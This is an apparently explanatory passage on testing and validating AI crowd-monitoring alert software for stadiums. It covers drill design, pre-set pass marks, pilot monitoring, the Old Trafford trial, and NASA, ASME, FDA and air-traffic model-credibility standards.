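The calculation assumes that the alerts are independent, but alerts on the same evening share staff, weather and radio traffic. If responses on the same evening have a correlation of 0.1, then 100 alerts, ten on each of ten evenings, give about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 13 points. Spreading the 100 alerts over more evenings would give a more precise estimate.

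The stadium should also record where each response fails. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish recommended, approved, commanded and realised actions in AI decision support for a Chinese telecommunications company's supply chain. Suppose that after 100 inserted alerts the operator decides to close the gate 80 times, the commander approves 75 closures, and stewards are in position in time for 60. The response rate is 60%, but 15 of the 20 failures after the operator's decision occur because stewards are not in position in time, and rewriting the alert would not fix that.

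### Why a drill can give the wrong response rate

Inserted alerts make the software look more reliable than it is. At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier for this stadium, an ordinary event has about 0.7 true alerts and 4.3 false ones, so 14% of alerts are true. Spreading 100 realistic inserted alerts over a season adds 3.3 alerts per event and raises the share that seem true to 48%. Operators may then respond more often because checking has become worthwhile. Keeping the share at 14% would require adding about 20 false alarms per event, which no safety officer should allow.

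Other differences can raise or lower the rate. Operators who know that a drill is under way may watch more closely, and they may be more willing to close a gate when the closure is imaginary and won't annoy anyone. Organisers also tend to hold drills when enough staff are free, which is when a response is easiest. But an operator who suspects that an alert is only an exercise may leave it while dealing with something real.

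A stadium can roughly estimate how much drills overstate live response by comparing how staff handle inserted and real faults on a familiar alarm. For example, staff might deal promptly with 90% of inserted turnstile faults but only 75% of real ones. If crowding alerts show the same proportional gap, a drill response rate of 60% corresponds to about 50% in live use. With a catch rate of 0.70 and a vigilance loss of 0.05, the expected gain then falls from 5.5 points to about 3.8. The gap may differ between the two kinds of alarm, so the stadium should report both figures.

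### Setting the pass marks in advance

Before the first drill, the stadium should use the break-even condition to write down which results would lead it to continue, stop or rebuild the model. It cannot yet measure the vigilance loss, so it might decide to continue only if the software would at least break even with a loss of 6 points, the size of the drop in the colonoscopy study.

With the catch rate and the response rate at the lower ends of their intervals, 0.52 and 0.50, the break-even loss is

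$$\frac{0.52 \times 0.50 \times 0.20}{1 - 0.52 \times 0.50} = 0.070,$$

or 7.0 points, so 60 correct responses out of 100 would pass. The same calculation for other results gives a rule that anyone can apply.

| Correct responses to 100 inserted alerts | Break-even vigilance loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 55 or more | Above 6 points even with $c$ and $r$ at the lower ends of their intervals | Start a limited pilot |
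| 19 to 54 | Above or below 6 points, depending on the true rates | Improve the alerts or collect more data |
| 18 or fewer | Below 6 points even with $c$ and $r$ at the upper ends | Stop |

The middle range is wide largely because the catch rate was estimated from only 30 missed hazards. The rule also needs a specified own-detection rate. At 86%, the top of the interval for that rate, the break-even loss for 60 correct responses would be about 5 points, and the software would fail.

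A separate rule should cover whether the model can use a single response rate. The stadium could hold half of the drills in quiet periods and half in busy ones. With 50 alerts in each group, a difference of more than 20 percentage points between the response rates is unlikely to be due to chance, and the model would need a separate rate for each period. Collecting more data to estimate a single average would not correct this error.

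Writing the rules down early matters because a manager may be tempted to change them after a disappointing result. A stadium that got 45 correct responses could pass the software by lowering its allowance for vigilance loss from 6 points to 4. Either allowance is defensible, but only if the manager chooses it before seeing the result.

### The pilot and what comes after it

In a limited pilot, operators use the alerts at some events, while the stadium keeps its usual number of stewards and has a supervisor who can switch the software off. The vigilance loss is the hardest quantity to measure. One way to measure it is to stage hazards on the camera feed and hold back the alert, so that operators can catch them only by watching the feed themselves.

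Suppose operators notice 80% of these silent hazards when they work without the software. With $c \cdot r = 0.42$, the software helps as long as they still notice at least 65.5% with it. If they notice 75 of 100 during the pilot, the whole 95% interval lies just above that minimum. If they notice 65 or fewer, the stadium should suspend the pilot without waiting for proof of harm, because the pilot involves a real crowd. With the catch and response rates at their lower ends, however, the minimum rises to about 73%. Operators would then need to notice 82 of the 100 for the whole interval to lie above it, which is more than they notice without the software, so one stadium's pilot may be inconclusive.

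Businesses with more frequent decisions can learn faster. Shen and colleagues report a 30-day matched field experiment at the Chinese retailer JD.com, in which decision software cut total inventory costs by 40.4% compared with previous practice. The experiment covered 61,430 orders, whereas a stadium would have two or three hazards in the same period. A month is also too short to show whether operators gradually stop responding to false alarms.

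The stadium therefore has to keep monitoring after the purchase. It could insert 20 alerts over every ten events and investigate if operators act correctly on fewer than ten of the alerts. If the true response rate is still 67.5%, this rule triggers a needless investigation about 3% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 40%, the rule detects the fall about 76% of the time.

### The trial at Old Trafford

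A successful test can leave much unmeasured, as a live trial at a football match shows. On 9 March 2025, Greater Manchester Police and researchers from the London School of Economics (LSE) tested crowd-monitoring software from N-AI when Manchester United played Arsenal at Old Trafford. *Using AI to improve public safety at public events* (Kirchmaier, 2025) describes the trial, which Kirchmaier's own research group ran with the police.

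A drone filmed the stadium and surrounding streets. The footage went over an encrypted connection to LSE's servers, where software analysed it and returned a map of the crowd to the police command team. A protest before the match made this a demanding test. The system processed more than two and a half hours of video, and Kirchmaier reports "100 per cent system reliability". This is useful evidence that the connection and software can work during a real operation. But even ten consecutive events without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of one event in four.

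Kirchmaier also writes that the technology helped the police make faster decisions, but he reports no decision times, no comparison with a command team or a match without the software, and no comparison of safety outcomes. The trial therefore provides no estimate of any of the four rates. Assistant Chief Constable Chris Sykes said that specialist officers' crowd estimates had been reasonable but much less accurate than the software's, though the article gives no reference count to check either against.

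There is also some doubt about what the police could see. According to Kirchmaier, the command team had real-time crowd-density data, but Sykes said the technology would "soon" be able to report density and crushing.

In a simple control, two experienced officers could have watched the same footage in separate rooms, one with the software's map and one without, and pressed a button whenever they saw a dangerous build-up. Comparing their times would have given a first indication of whether the map speeds up recognition. A fair comparison would need more matches, with the officers taking turns using the map.

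### What established standards require

Organisations that rely on simulations have also had to decide how much evidence is enough. NASA's current standard is the *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024). NASA (2026) has since published a handbook for applying it, with added guidance on AI models.

Under its modeling standard, NASA grades each use of a model red, yellow or green, based on how bad the consequences of a wrong decision could be and how much the decision depends on the model. Red uses are clear candidates for meeting all of the standard's requirements, managers have discretion over yellow uses, and green uses have no critical need to meet them.

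Because a crowd crush can kill people, a decision to rely on the software falls in the worst of five consequence classes. The grade is red if the stadium has only the model, even if it adds plenty of data from similar venues. Once the stadium has some test data from its own control room in real conditions, the grade improves to yellow because the decision then depends less on the model, but it never reaches green. Using the same model to decide whether to begin shadow running could be green, since operators would not see the software's output and a wrong decision would waste only some time and money.

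NASA also rates the evidence from 0 to 4 on eleven factors. The next table shows the control-room model's ratings on four of them. These ratings are judgements, and another assessor might differ by a level.

| Factor | Before the checks | After replay, shadow running and drills |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the input numbers | 1: informal conversations with supervisors | 2: documented measurements with intervals, though not for the vigilance loss |
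| Validation | 1: staff agree that the formula addresses the question | 2: rates from some drills correctly predict the results of others |
| Treatment of uncertainty | 2: ranges for the inputs, with doubts about the structure handled separately | 3: all the known uncertainties carried through to the result |
| Knowledge of sensitivities | 4: calculated exactly for three of the four rates | 4 |

Before any testing, this model scores 4 for sensitivity and 1 for validation. Averaging the scores would hide the weak validation, and NASA advises against combining the factors. A 4 for validation requires measurements from the real system in its real environment, across its full operating range. The stadium has one hazard per event, so it may never reach that score.

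Medical regulators use a similar approach. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, is the current edition of an engineering standard for models of medical devices. ASME (2026) has added a worked example about fatigue tests of a knee implant component. The US Food and Drug Administration extended the method in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

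Pathmanathan (2024) explains in a webinar that a manufacturer first states the question, the model's role in answering it, and the risk from a wrong answer. The question must be specific, so "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The manufacturer then sets a target for each kind of evidence according to the risk, and argues before the study that the planned evidence will be enough. After the study, it repeats the assessment with the actual results, including how close the predictions are to any safety threshold.

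In one example, Pathmanathan grades a laboratory test by whether it used one sample, several but too few for statistics, or a statistically relevant number. For the response rate, the rough equivalents would be one match, a season with four relevant alerts, and 100 inserted alerts.

The FDA's guidance covers physics-based and other first-principles models. It doesn't cover formulas about human behaviour, so a stadium checking one can borrow only the guidance's method. The guidance also doesn't specify how much credibility a particular submission needs, so the stadium has to set its own pass marks.

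European air traffic managers use the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM), which dates from the mid-2000s and was last revised in 2010. The evidence it calls for depends mainly on how mature a concept is. For example, in *Validation Strategy*, Wever, Save and colleagues (2014) judged that their new certification method was still at an early stage and planned to collect users' opinions with a questionnaire. At a later stage, V3, reviewers judge whether a concept is ready for industrial development (SESAR Joint Undertaking, 2015). The methodology accounts for the consequences of error through a safety case, a documented argument that the system will be safe enough.

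Passing V3 does not guarantee the predicted benefit. *ATM Validation for a Digitalised ATM*, a CORDIS call for research on improving the method, asked for studies of how benefits validated at that stage differ from those seen in operation. *Thinking Validation* (Smith, Cavanagh and Twigger, 2022) also argues for updating the method, partly because it was designed for tools that help people in their existing roles rather than AI that changes those roles. Stadium decision support mostly helps people in their existing roles, as long as the operator still makes the decision.

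### Can a small venue afford this?

The full sequence is expensive. If two people each reviewed 120 three-hour events, the replay alone would take 720 hours. A venue with ten hazards a year would see only one or two relevant alerts in that time, and its manager could reasonably object that the testing might cost more than the software.

A venue can run the cheapest checks first and stop as soon as one fails. The value-of-information calculation gives an upper limit on what each check is worth. Venues can also pool their data. Detecting a fall from 80% to 74% in the share of silent hazards that operators notice on their own takes about 770 such hazards with the software and as many without it. One stadium could hardly stage that many, but sixteen could if each staged about 50 with the software and 50 without it.

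Pooling gives an average, and each venue then has to decide how far to trust its own results instead. A standard method gives the venue's own estimate the weight

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true rates between venues and $\sigma$ is the standard error of the venue's own estimate. Suppose the average response rate is 60% and $\tau$ is 10 points. A venue whose operators acted on one of four live alerts has a $\sigma$ of about 24 points, so its own 25% gets a weight of only 0.14 and the combined estimate is 55%. With 100 inserted alerts of its own, the weight would be about 0.81.

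The method works only if the pooled venues are comparable and use the same definitions of a hazard and a correct response. A stadium where a police commander must approve each closure doesn't belong in a pool of stadiums where the operator decides alone. The venue comparison in the previous section can help form the pools. If nobody has comparable data, a small venue can still run its own drills, but it may not be able to measure the vigilance loss.

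### Do software updates make earlier tests worthless?

A supplier may update its software several times a season, so a catch rate measured in August may be out of date by October. If the stadium had to run a new pilot after every update, it would be testing almost constantly.

Software engineers use regression testing for this, checking after each change that the older functions still work. NASA lists it as a way to verify a model. The stadium can keep its recordings of the 30 missed hazards and run each new version on them before installing it. The stadium should not give the recordings to the supplier, who might tune the software to pass the test.

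Suppose the old version caught 21 of the 30 hazards and the new one catches 24. The stadium should compare the results for each hazard as well as the totals. If the new version catches five hazards that the old one missed but misses two that the old one caught, the improvement could easily be luck. When two equally good versions differ on seven hazards, the split is at least as uneven as five to two about 45% of the time. The two new misses may still deserve attention if both are at the same gate.

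The changes in an update determine which other tests the stadium must repeat. A faster algorithm with the same alerts and a similar false-alarm rate gives little reason to repeat the drills. A new display, or twice as many false alarms, could change how operators respond, so the stadium should measure the response rate again. The vigilance loss is harder to judge, because operators may relax after hearing that the new version is better. The stadium can ask for a contract that requires notice of each update and allows a return to the previous version. It can also insert extra alerts and silent hazards in the weeks after installation.
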